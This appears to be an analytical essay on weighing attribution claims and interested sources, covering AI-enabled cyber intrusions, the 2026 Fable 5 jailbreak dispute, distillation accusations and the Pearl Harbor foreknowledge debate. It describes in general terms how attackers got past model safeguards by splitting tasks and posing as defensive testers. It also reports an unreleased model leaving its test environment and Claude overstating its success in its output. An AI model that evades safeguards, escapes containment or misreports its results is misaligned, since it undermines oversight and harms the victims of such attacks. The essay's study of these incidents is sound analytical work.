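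In the five days between disclosure and admission, a government could have sent the times and network addresses in Hugging Face's records to every large AI developer, including the Chinese ones, and asked each to search its logs for a match. OpenAI needed only about a day to make the connection once its own alert had led it to look. On 20 July, OpenAI also publicly described a separate incident in which one of its unreleased models had left a test environment and posted on GitHub, as Axios reported. That was a good reason to consider an accidental escape as a possible explanation for the intrusion, though it did not show that OpenAI was behind it.

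### Anthropic's accusation of November 2025

On 13 November 2025, eight months before the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in a spying campaign. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September. The operators targeted about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. They divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and told the model that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

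Anthropic was well placed to identify the machine, because the attackers had used its service and it had their prompts. In its report, Anthropic described each stage of the campaign and where people had stepped in. It also admitted that Claude's output had sometimes overstated its success, for example by listing passwords as obtained when they did not work. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the victims and the authorities.

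The published case for a Chinese state group was much thinner. Anthropic did not explain what connected the accounts to China, or their users to the Chinese government rather than a criminal group or private contractor. Security researchers complained that the report also lacked technical indicators, such as network addresses and hashes of malicious files, which other organizations could have used to search their systems for the same intruder. Some doubted that an AI had done so much of the work, and others suspected a commercial or political motive. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get open models regulated out of existence.

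Anthropic first wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second, and soon corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The error did not affect the attribution, but Anthropic was asking readers to trust evidence they could not see, and the mistake made that harder.

There can be good reasons to withhold such evidence, since publishing it may expose the victims or teach the attackers how to avoid detection. Anthropic may well have had strong grounds for blaming China, but readers had no way to tell, and "high confidence" only described how sure the company was. China denied involvement and objected to accusations without evidence. A government would say this whether it was innocent or guilty, so the denial should hardly change anyone's estimate.

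The Hugging Face intrusion showed that agents could carry out thousands of steps against a real company without anyone directing them. There is now much less reason to doubt that AI could do most of the work in such a campaign, but the intrusion provides no evidence about who used Claude in 2025.

Repetition has also made the accusation look more settled than it is. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) states as fact that "China-linked groups" used Claude against foreign governments and critical infrastructure. "China-linked" is vaguer than Anthropic's finding, since it could describe a private gang, and "groups" implies several suspects when Anthropic identified one.

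A company can protect its sources and still publish more than Anthropic did. It can report separately how confident it is in identifying the model, the operators and the state, and describe the kinds of evidence behind each, such as payment records or a match with an earlier campaign. It can also let a government or an independent laboratory examine the full file and say publicly whether it agrees. Zhou Hongyi, a founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, asked for something similar after the Hugging Face intrusion. In remarks translated by ChinaTalk, he said disclosures should separate confirmed facts, speculation and points that still lack evidence. He added that AI now makes it easy to produce a technical analysis that looks professional but is wrong.

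### Counting the same evidence twice

An example with invented numbers shows how repetition can distort an attribution. A company reports an intrusion, and past experience suggests that states carry out 30 percent of intrusions like it. The prior probability that a state was responsible is therefore 0.30. Investigators then find that the intruder was active during office hours in the time zone of a rival's capital. They judge this clue to be three times as likely if a state was responsible as if someone else was.

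In 100 such cases, states would be responsible for 30. If the clue appears in 60 percent of the state cases and 20 percent of the others, it will appear in 18 state cases and 14 others. Seeing the clue therefore raises the probability that a state was responsible from 0.30 to 18 out of 32, or about 0.56. The clue is three times as likely to appear in a state case, so the odds rise from 3 to 7 to 9 to 7.

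Suppose that an intelligence agency then sends the official a second report about the intruder's office hours. If the agency took this information from the company's report, it adds no new evidence, and the probability is still 0.56. An official who does not notice this will multiply by three again and get odds of 27 to 7, or a probability of 0.79, which is high enough that many people would act on it.

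| Situation | State cases | Other cases | Probability that a state did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any clue | 30 | 70 | 0.30 |
| With the clue | 18 | 14 | 0.56 |
| With the same clue counted twice | 10.8 | 2.8 | 0.79, which is false |
| With a clue that others often fake | 18 | 31.5 | 0.36 |

The figure of 0.79 would be correct if the second report contained an independent clue of equal strength, such as a payment from a ministry's bank account. The official has to find out whether it does. McNamara and the Joint Chiefs did not make this check on 4 August 1964, when they counted one translation several times.

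The last row of the table allows for faked clues like those in Olympic Destroyer. If other attackers imitate the rival's office hours so often that the clue appears in 45 percent of their cases, the clue is only a third more likely to appear when a state is responsible than when they are, and it raises the probability that a state is responsible to only 0.36.

The result also depends on the prior, or starting estimate. With a prior of 0.10 instead of 0.30, the same genuine clue raises the estimate only to 0.25. During a crisis, officials tend to start with a high prior for the country they are already worried about, as they did with Iraq in 1998. They should write down the prior and their reasons for it before they look at the evidence. Otherwise they may count the crisis twice, once in the prior and again when they treat the timing of the intrusion as a clue.

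## How serious is it, and who gains from the report? The Fable 5 order

Everyone agreed in June 2026 that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Amazon told both Anthropic and the government. People disagreed about how dangerous the finding was, and almost everyone in a position to judge had a stake in the answer.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 had few safeguards against hacking and went only to vetted organizations that protect important software. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and pass suspicious ones to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard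 no objection.

That week Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to give them cyberattack information that its safeguards should have blocked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, and that the finding reached the cabinet almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials that had been scheduled for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day, and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

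Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) noted that it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request. If officials asked for the tests, the report was less independent than it seemed.

The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic's side said it was told in a 1 p.m. call to take down both models within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's export control letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic could not check which of its users were foreigners, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models worldwide.

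### What the letter left out

Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of his letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). But Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that he cited a general risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern getting hold of the models. Anthropic had to infer from its conversations with officials that a jailbreak was the immediate concern, and said that night that it had received only verbal evidence of one. The restriction applied "until further notice". Lutnick explained how to apply for a license, but neither news account mentions a test that the models would have to pass.

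A jailbreak of Fable 5 cannot explain the whole order, because Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which had few of the safeguards that a jailbreak gets around. Officials also worried about who was using Mythos. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reported suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. Herrera and Nolan relayed a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of 111 that the government had already approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's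 report gave officials an opportunity to impose controls that some of them already wanted.

At first, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. By 26 June they had accepted a weaker standard. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes a second letter from Lutnick, which let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but did not mention Fable 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the main concern was who could use it.

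Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, listed what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and address them without waiting for a complaint;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

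Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Only the first commitment bears directly on Amazon's finding. Anthropic also offered the government early access to future models for testing, which an executive order of 2 June had called on developers to provide voluntarily. Officials had complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic failed to "honor" that order. By the end of the month, officials had obtained much of what the order called for.

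### Could weaker models do the same?

A jailbreak is dangerous to the extent that it lets an attacker do something they couldn't do before. If a free model can already find a software flaw, an attacker gains little by tricking Fable 5 into finding it. The most useful check is therefore to give the same task to weaker models that anyone can use and compare their results with Fable 5's.

Amazon reported that Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and, for one of them, had written code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's results for other models.

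| Model | Developer | Could it identify the same flaws? | Could it produce the same demonstration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Not stated | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
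| Kimi K2.7 | Moonshot AI | Yes | Yes |

Kimi K2.7 is the most important entry because its developer, Moonshot, is Chinese. Taking Fable 5 away from Chinese military intelligence does little good if a Chinese model can do the same work.

Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and reached a similar conclusion. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, and that the model had done what defenders need it to do. Her opinion is useful, although Anthropic chose her and gave her the report. More than 100 security experts and executives later signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. Their argument is about the models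 in general and does not replace a test of what Amazon found.

Anthropic's comparison also has weaknesses. The company ran it itself and published the conclusions without saying how many attempts each model needed or what help it received. Finding a flaw is much easier for a model that has been pointed to the right file than for one searching a whole program. Anthropic had also said on 12 June that the flaws were previously known, so some of the models may have been trained on descriptions of them.

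Better records would not fix another problem, which is that the comparison covered what Fable 5 did in Amazon's tests, while officials needed to know what else someone could do with the same technique. Easy tasks reveal little about this, because strong and weak models both succeed at them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on the two models, shows how much the choice of task matters. When asked to reproduce a known flaw from a description, Mythos 5 succeeded 83.8 percent of the time and Opus 4.8 78.1 percent. When asked for a working exploit against part of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 percent of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 percent.

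Even if Amazon's technique had removed every safeguard on Fable 5, the model would still have looked much like Opus 4.8 on tasks of the first kind. An investigator would therefore use the technique on tasks like the Firefox one to find out how serious it was. A success rate near 9 percent would support Anthropic, and one near 88 percent would justify the government's alarm. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but it did not describe such a test.

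### The government's case

Officials had good reasons to worry about Fable 5 even if Amazon's examples were minor. Mythos 5, the model under its safeguards, was unusually dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and judged it capable of attacking small business networks with weak security once it had initial access. It was better at this than any publicly available model the institute had tested.

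The safeguards were also less secure than Anthropic's summary suggested. On 12 June the company said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks a wide range of harmful behavior. That was accurate, but the British institute had made what Anthropic's launch announcement described as progress towards one. Within hours of gaining access, its testers found a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. They could not make it complete long attacks reliably, and were still working on that when Fable 5 came out.

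The institute called these results interim and warned against judging the strength of the safeguards by how long the results took to obtain. They still matter more than Amazon's examples, because they come from a government body with no investment in either company and show a jailbreak becoming more powerful. American officials could read them in the system card from the day of the release. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that the same institute had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Fable 5 may therefore have been better protected than GPT-5.5, but its abilities were also more dangerous. An administration official similarly told Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set.

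Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking called the company "overly confident" and told Axios that none of this would have happened if it had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. The complaint has some merit, because a company that releases a model with known risks should be ready to act when someone reports a problem. But it is hard to judge Anthropic's response without knowing what officials told it before the 90-minute deadline.

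Under this pressure, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within Lutnick's department, examined the safeguards from before and after this change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". This evidence is the most awkward for the government because it covers the safeguards in place when Lutnick issued the order, though it would be more persuasive if it came directly from CAISI. Lutnick's statements are less specific. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote in the letter of 26 June that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and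 that appropriate safeguards were in place.

The end of the controls does not show who was right, because Anthropic could say that the government had dropped a minor complaint, and the government could say that it had forced the company to fix a serious problem.

### A scale for jailbreaks

After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

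Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to get a provisional level:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other models.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
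- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the provisional level if it seems to understate the danger, but they may never lower it.

Anthropic illustrated the first criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

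The scores below are illustrative. They apply the draft to public descriptions of Amazon's finding, and neither Anthropic nor the government has endorsed them.

| Criterion | Illustrative score | Reason | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | Weaker models could do everything Anthropic checked | Success on tasks that weaker models fail |
| Breadth | Low | It worked on several flaws, but the range of tasks is unclear | Success on other kinds of attack |
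| Ease of weaponization | Fairly high | Anthropic itself called the jailbreak relatively simple | Evidence that users needed skill or many attempts |
| Discoverability | Unclear | A trusted company kept the details private, which lowers the score | Evidence that other people had found it independently |
| Overall | CJS-0 | Scoring stops at the first criterion | Any capability gain above zero |

Anthropic defended itself by saying that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. On Anthropic's own scale, the first point makes the jailbreak more serious, because more people can use it, and the second makes it less serious. The simplicity is harmless only if the jailbreak adds no capability beyond what other models offer, so the overall score depends almost entirely on the comparison with those models. If further testing showed even a modest gain, the other three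 scores would count too.

A company facing an accusation has an interest in how such a scale works, and the rule about zero gain favors Anthropic in this case, but the rule is still sensible. A separate CNAS proposal, published on 26 June before Anthropic released its own, also gives a low rating to capabilities that people can get elsewhere. It adds a useful criterion, depth, which distinguishes a jailbreak that works on one question from one that works throughout a long task by an agent. The British institute's testers were making progress on the second kind.

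Official wording will also need careful reading. In the system card for a later model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". If the term means the same as in the draft scale, this does not rule out a jailbreak at CJS-3, the level called "high".

### Who stood to gain

Amazon had conflicting interests. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so a report that damaged the company would cost Amazon money, which makes exaggeration less likely. But Amazon also develops competing AI models, and as a large cloud provider it has to protect its own customers from hackers. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes Amazon's finding as a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary, which the government acted on without independent validation or a public written record. Rasser is right about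 the process, but "competitor" describes only part of Amazon's position. Jassy had also raised concerns about all the leading models, but the order that followed covered only one company.

Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. If each had tested Fable 5 separately, their calls would strongly support Amazon's finding and raise its discoverability score. If they had only heard about the finding from Amazon or one another, their calls added no evidence. CNAS wrote that researchers at several companies had jailbroken the model, whereas Axios reported only that the companies called. An official could have settled this by asking each caller for its own test records.

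Anthropic had even more reason to play the finding down. It had filed confidentially to go public, and investors had recently valued it at $965 billion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that open hostility with the administration could obstruct the share sale. That risk also gave Anthropic a reason to settle, so its promises of 30 June are weak evidence that it thought the original complaint was justified.

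The government was not a neutral judge either. In March the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Officials and the company both described the June dispute partly in terms of trust and personality. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that in September Lutnick declared Anthropic "back on the right side" with the administration, a comment on the relationship that reveals little about the safeguards. Still, hostility to Anthropic is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in June the administration also asked OpenAI, with which it had no such feud, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

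### When Anthropic was the accuser

Four months earlier, Anthropic had been the accuser in a similar dispute. On 23 February 2026 it said that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, which means training their own models on Claude's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models, but American companies forbid competitors from distilling theirs. OpenAI and Google had made related claims on 12 February.

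| Accuser | Whom it accused | Figures | Evidence it described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 exchanges with Claude | Account data that it traced to particular researchers |
| Anthropic | Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million exchanges | Account data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| Anthropic | MiniMax | More than 13 million exchanges | Account data and the timing of MiniMax's product plans |
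| OpenAI | DeepSeek | No overall count | Accounts linked to DeepSeek staff, and attempts to get around access restrictions |
| Google | Companies and researchers around the world, without naming a Chinese laboratory | More than 100,000 prompts in one campaign | The pattern of the prompts |

Google's report does not support treating the three claims as a single accusation against China, although people often cite them that way. OpenAI made its claim in a memo to the House committee on competition with China, and Google published its claim in a report on security threats.

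Outsiders could check very little of this because the accusers did not publish the account records they held. Readers could, however, calculate from Anthropic's figures that MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, for less than 1 percent. A headline that paired DeepSeek's name with the total of 16 million exchanges would therefore mislead. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of harm, since one exchange may be a short answer and another a long, carefully reasoned solution.

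The baseline question is harder to answer for distillation than in the Fable 5 case. Measuring how much the Chinese laboratories gained requires knowing how good their models would have been without Claude's outputs. An investigator can check a jailbreak by giving another model the same task, but checking distillation would mean training a large model again without the disputed data, and only the accused laboratories could do that faithfully. Even if Anthropic was right about every account, it may have had no reliable measure of the damage.

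Anthropic nevertheless argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for controls on exports of advanced chips to China, because laboratories need chips to distill at scale. It added that people who saw rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls had failed were overlooking how much of that progress depended on American models. Anthropic had long supported such controls, and it published the accusation a month after the administration eased the rules on selling some Nvidia chips to China.

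The argument is reasonable, since training on Claude's outputs does take computing power. But the figures could also support the opposite conclusion. If a laboratory can make up for a shortage of chips by copying another company's answers, chip controls are less effective than their supporters hoped, and the obvious remedy is to stop the copying. Anthropic also tried to do this by releasing Fable 5 with a classifier that sends suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8.

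The government responded in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign organizations, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". He promised to share information with American companies and to explore ways to hold the offenders accountable. The State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments, and a House committee approved a bill that would identify the organizations responsible and allow sanctions against them. None of these steps included the chip controls that Anthropic had argued for.

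Kratsios wrote in the memo that the government had its own information, but he published none of it. His figure of tens of thousands of proxy accounts is close to Anthropic's. The intelligence agencies may have confirmed Anthropic's report independently, or Kratsios may have repeated it.

The three laboratories did not respond to reporters when Anthropic made its accusation. The Chinese embassy in Washington later called the American allegations groundless, accused the United States of unjustifiably suppressing Chinese companies, and said that China took intellectual property seriously, but it did not address the accounts. The laboratories could have replied more usefully by letting an outside auditor see where their training data came from, although they would have had to trust the auditor with some of their most valuable secrets.

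### How to use an interested source

An official who ignored every interested source in these two cases would have had little evidence left, because the companies knew the most through their own involvement. Amazon found the jailbreak, Anthropic ran the comparison, and the companies whose models were copied held the account records.

The official should first write down what each party would gain or lose from each possible answer, and give extra weight to statements that hurt the party making them. Amazon's statement put its own investment at risk. Anthropic published the British institute's partial success in the same document it used to defend the release. Both statements deserve more trust than Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as minor, which served its interests.

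The next step is to ask for material that makes the source's motives irrelevant. If an independent laboratory can run Amazon's prompts on Fable 5 and Kimi K2.7, it no longer matters why Amazon made the call. Anthropic reported a first comparison with other models on the night of the order, so the basic check did not need weeks. In the distillation case, Anthropic could have let a government laboratory examine a random sample of the 24,000 accounts, including some it had been less sure about.

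Each side should also be able to make the test harder for the other. Amazon could choose tasks it expected a jailbroken Fable 5 to do well on, and Anthropic could choose the weaker models for comparison. Someone with no stake in either company would then run the tests.

A source's evidence should be judged separately from the policy it recommends. Anthropic knows more than anyone about who used its accounts, but this gives it no special authority on chip exports. Amazon's knowledge of a jailbreak did not qualify it to decide whether hundreds of millions of people should lose access to a model, and there is no evidence that Jassy asked for the cutoff.

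Finally, whoever checks the claim should publish their own account of the result. CAISI could describe which safeguards it tested, how Fable 5 compared with weaker models and how confident it was, without revealing how the jailbreak worked. The public would then not need to rely on the company whose model was tested to report the government laboratory's findings.

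## What did the accusing government already know? The Pearl Harbor debate

When a government gains from an attack, critics may suspect that it knew the attack was coming. One long-running suspicion of this kind concerns Pearl Harbor, where Japanese aircraft killed 2,403 people on 7 December 1941. Nobody disputes that Japan attacked, but people still argue about what President Roosevelt's government knew beforehand. Roosevelt wanted to help Britain defeat Germany, but most Americans opposed entering the war until the attack.

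### The case against Roosevelt

Critics accuse Roosevelt of provoking Japan, of knowing that it would attack Pearl Harbor, and of keeping warnings from the commanders there. Each charge needs its own evidence, though people often treat the three as one.

John T. Flynn, a journalist who had helped found the antiwar America First Committee, published an early version of the case in 1944. The historian Charles Beard followed in 1948 with a more careful book, which argued mainly that Roosevelt had publicly promised peace while privately steering toward war. Rear Admiral Robert Theobald, who was at Pearl Harbor during the attack, went further in 1954, claiming that Roosevelt had left the fleet there as bait and withheld decoded messages from its commander. In *Day of Deceit* (1999), the journalist Robert Stinnett added the claim that the Navy had tracked the approaching Japanese carriers by radio.

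The charge of provocation has the most support. In the summer of 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets and stopped selling oil to Japan, which had been buying most of its oil from America. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wrote in his diary on 25 November that the question was how to "maneuver" the Japanese into firing the first shot "without allowing too much danger to ourselves". Two days later the Army told its commander in Hawaii, Lieutenant General Walter Short, that the United States wanted Japan to "commit the first overt act", but that he should not let this jeopardize his defense. Officials expected Japan to strike in Southeast Asia, perhaps at British or Dutch territory, and worried that Congress would not go to war over that. They wanted Japan to shoot first, but that does not mean they wanted it to destroy the fleet.

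Stinnett's main evidence of provocation is an October 1940 memorandum by Arthur McCollum, a lieutenant commander in naval intelligence. McCollum proposed eight steps against Japan, including a trade embargo, and wrote that if they led Japan to commit an overt act of war, "so much the better". He sent it to two captains, one of whom, Dudley Knox, replied that the United States should not start anything in Asia that would make it harder to help Britain. The government later took several of the eight steps, but there is no evidence that Roosevelt saw the memorandum, and other officials had their own reasons to propose an embargo. In November 1941 the heads of the Army and Navy advised Roosevelt in writing to avoid war with Japan because Germany was the more dangerous enemy.

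### What the decoded messages contained

The charge that the American government knew of the attack in advance rests largely on Magic, the code name for the Japanese diplomatic messages that American codebreakers could read. The Department of Defense's *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (1995), a review by Under Secretary Edwin Dorn, sets out which warnings reached Washington, Short, and Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet.

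| Date in 1941 | Warning | Washington | Kimmel | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | Tokyo asks its Honolulu consulate for the exact positions of ships in Pearl Harbor (the "bomb plot" message) | Yes | No | No |
| 26–28 November | Tokyo sets up a "winds" code for emergencies | Yes | Yes | No |
| 27 November | Washington sends a "war warning" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 December | The Japanese navy changes its radio call signs unexpectedly | Yes | Yes | No |
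| 2 December | American intelligence has lost track of four Japanese carriers | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3–6 December | Japanese diplomats burn their codes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 December | Tokyo tells its Washington embassy to expect a 14-part reply | Yes | No | No |
| 7 December | The last part ends negotiations, and Tokyo orders delivery at 1 p.m. Washington time | Yes | No | No |

Only the bomb plot message pointed clearly to Pearl Harbor. But Tokyo also asked for less detailed reports on ships in other ports, and an officer who read the message before the attack might have suspected sabotage. The other messages showed that war was close but not where it would begin. Japan had not told its ambassadors in Washington about the attack, so even reading all their messages perfectly could not have revealed it.

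One o'clock in Washington was 7:30 in the morning in Hawaii, shortly before the attack. General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, saw the order on the morning of 7 December and was certain something would happen at that hour. He sent a warning to Hawaii and other commands. The Army's radio link to Hawaii was down, so the warning went by commercial telegraph and reached Short after the attack. Critics say Marshall should have telephoned, and he probably should have, although he worried that Japan could listen in. But he would have had no reason to send a warning if he had been part of a plan to keep the commanders in Hawaii from learning of the danger.

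People have argued most about the "winds" message, which would have proved little even if the Navy had received it. On 19 November 1941 Tokyo told its diplomats to listen for a false weather forecast in the news broadcast if relations with a country were "in danger". "East wind rain" meant the United States. From late 1943 Captain Laurance Safford, a Navy codebreaker, claimed that the Navy had picked up this forecast on 4 December 1941. A congressional committee investigated his claim and found that no genuine signal had arrived before the attack.

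The National Security Agency's history of the affair, by Hanyok and David Mowry, reaches the same conclusion and attributes the accounts of a broadcast to some witnesses' flawed or fabricated memory, according to History News Network. The chapter reproduced as O'Reilly's *The Winds Execute* explains that Safford borrowed the three phrases from Tokyo's instructions because he could not recall the text. O'Reilly's *The Winds Controversy Resurfaces* recounts that another witness, Ralph Briggs, claimed in the late 1970s to have copied the message himself. Even if he had, Washington would have learned from it only that relations with Japan were in danger, and Washington had already sent a war warning a week earlier.

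### The missing carriers

A radio track of the Japanese fleet would be much better evidence of foreknowledge. Stinnett argued that the carriers broke radio silence and that the Navy followed them across the Pacific. American records contradict this, showing that by 2 December nobody had heard the four carriers transmit for 15 to 25 days. Kimmel assumed that they were in home waters, which was reasonable because carriers had gone quiet several times earlier that year. But he did not tell Short or send out long-range air patrols to check.

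In a prize-winning 2008 article that the U.S. Naval Institute lists as "Catching the Fox Unaware", Hanyok also described how Japan kept the carrier fleet off the air and broadcast misleading signals from elsewhere.

Stinnett also claimed that the Americans were reading Japan's naval code, but they could read very little of it at the time. Washington had too few codebreakers and linguists, and gave diplomatic messages priority. When Navy analysts decoded the old naval messages in 1945 and 1946, they found clues to the attack, such as preparations for refueling at sea. With more staff, the Navy might have found these clues before the attack, but they are not evidence that anyone did.

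John Toland, another writer, relied on the diary of a Dutch naval attaché, Johan Ranneft. According to Toland, American intelligence officers told Ranneft on 6 December that two Japanese carriers were northwest of Honolulu, where the attack would come from. But the diary places them to the west, which reviewers took to mean near the Marshall Islands, far to the southwest. Ranneft also wrote that nobody at the meeting mentioned a possible air attack on Honolulu.

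The plot would also have made little sense. An attack on an alert fleet would have outraged Americans just as much, so Roosevelt did not need the Japanese to succeed. War with Japan might not have led to war with Germany either. Decoded messages suggested that Germany would join in, but Hitler could have broken that promise, and the United States would meanwhile have lost ships it needed for both wars.

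### Why the warnings look plain now

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a RAND Corporation analyst, asked why officials with so many warnings were surprised. She borrowed two terms from communications engineering. A signal is evidence that points to what will happen, and noise is everything that points elsewhere or means nothing. She argued that the true signals arrived amid a mass of noise, including reports of Japanese troop movements toward Southeast Asia. Many of those reports were also true, because Japan attacked there the same day as Pearl Harbor.

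An Army radar crew picked up the Japanese planes about fifty minutes before they reached the fleet. An officer assumed they were American bombers, which were in fact due from California that morning and coming from roughly the same direction. The radar could have shown the same blip if he had been right.

"After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," Wohlstetter wrote. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, but gave each a different ending. Each group tended to rate its ending as more likely, given the facts, than people who had heard no ending did. When he asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, they still could not ignore it.

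Readers of the table above have the same problem, because it leaves out the noise. The Department of Defense review concedes that, with hindsight, the decoded messages together "point strongly toward an attack on Pearl Harbor". It adds that perhaps nobody read them together in 1941.

The historian David Kahn disagreed with Wohlstetter and thought the main problem was that American intelligence had collected too little, since no message it had decoded mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. Kahn is probably right on the question of where Japan would strike, but Wohlstetter better explains why the few useful clues, such as the bomb plot message, did not stand out. Neither argument excuses every official, because even without hindsight, Washington should have checked how Short had responded to the war warning. He reported only precautions against sabotage, and nobody in the War Department noticed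 what was missing.

### What the investigators were allowed to see

The government held nine inquiries between 1941 and 1946. They reached different conclusions partly because some investigators could not examine the decoded messages.

| Inquiry | Access to the decoded messages | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Navy Secretary Frank Knox, December 1941 | Knew about them through his office | Neither service in Hawaii was ready, and neither commander had some of the warnings held in Washington |
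| Roberts Commission, 1941–42 | Did not examine them | Both commanders were guilty of "dereliction of duty" |
| Hart inquiry, 1944 | Relied on testimony | None; Hart's task was to preserve naval witnesses' accounts |
| Army Pearl Harbor Board, 1944 | Only near the end of its work | Criticized Short, Marshall, Marshall's chief planner and the Secretary of State |
| Navy Court of Inquiry, 1944 | Yes, after Kimmel pressed for them | No serious blame for anyone in the Navy; the Navy's chief, Admiral Ernest King, disagreed |
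| Clarke, Clausen and Hewitt inquiries, 1944–45 | Yes | Followed up gaps, including how officials had handled the messages |
| Joint congressional committee, 1945–46 | Yes, and it published them | Errors of judgment in Hawaii, and failures in Washington |

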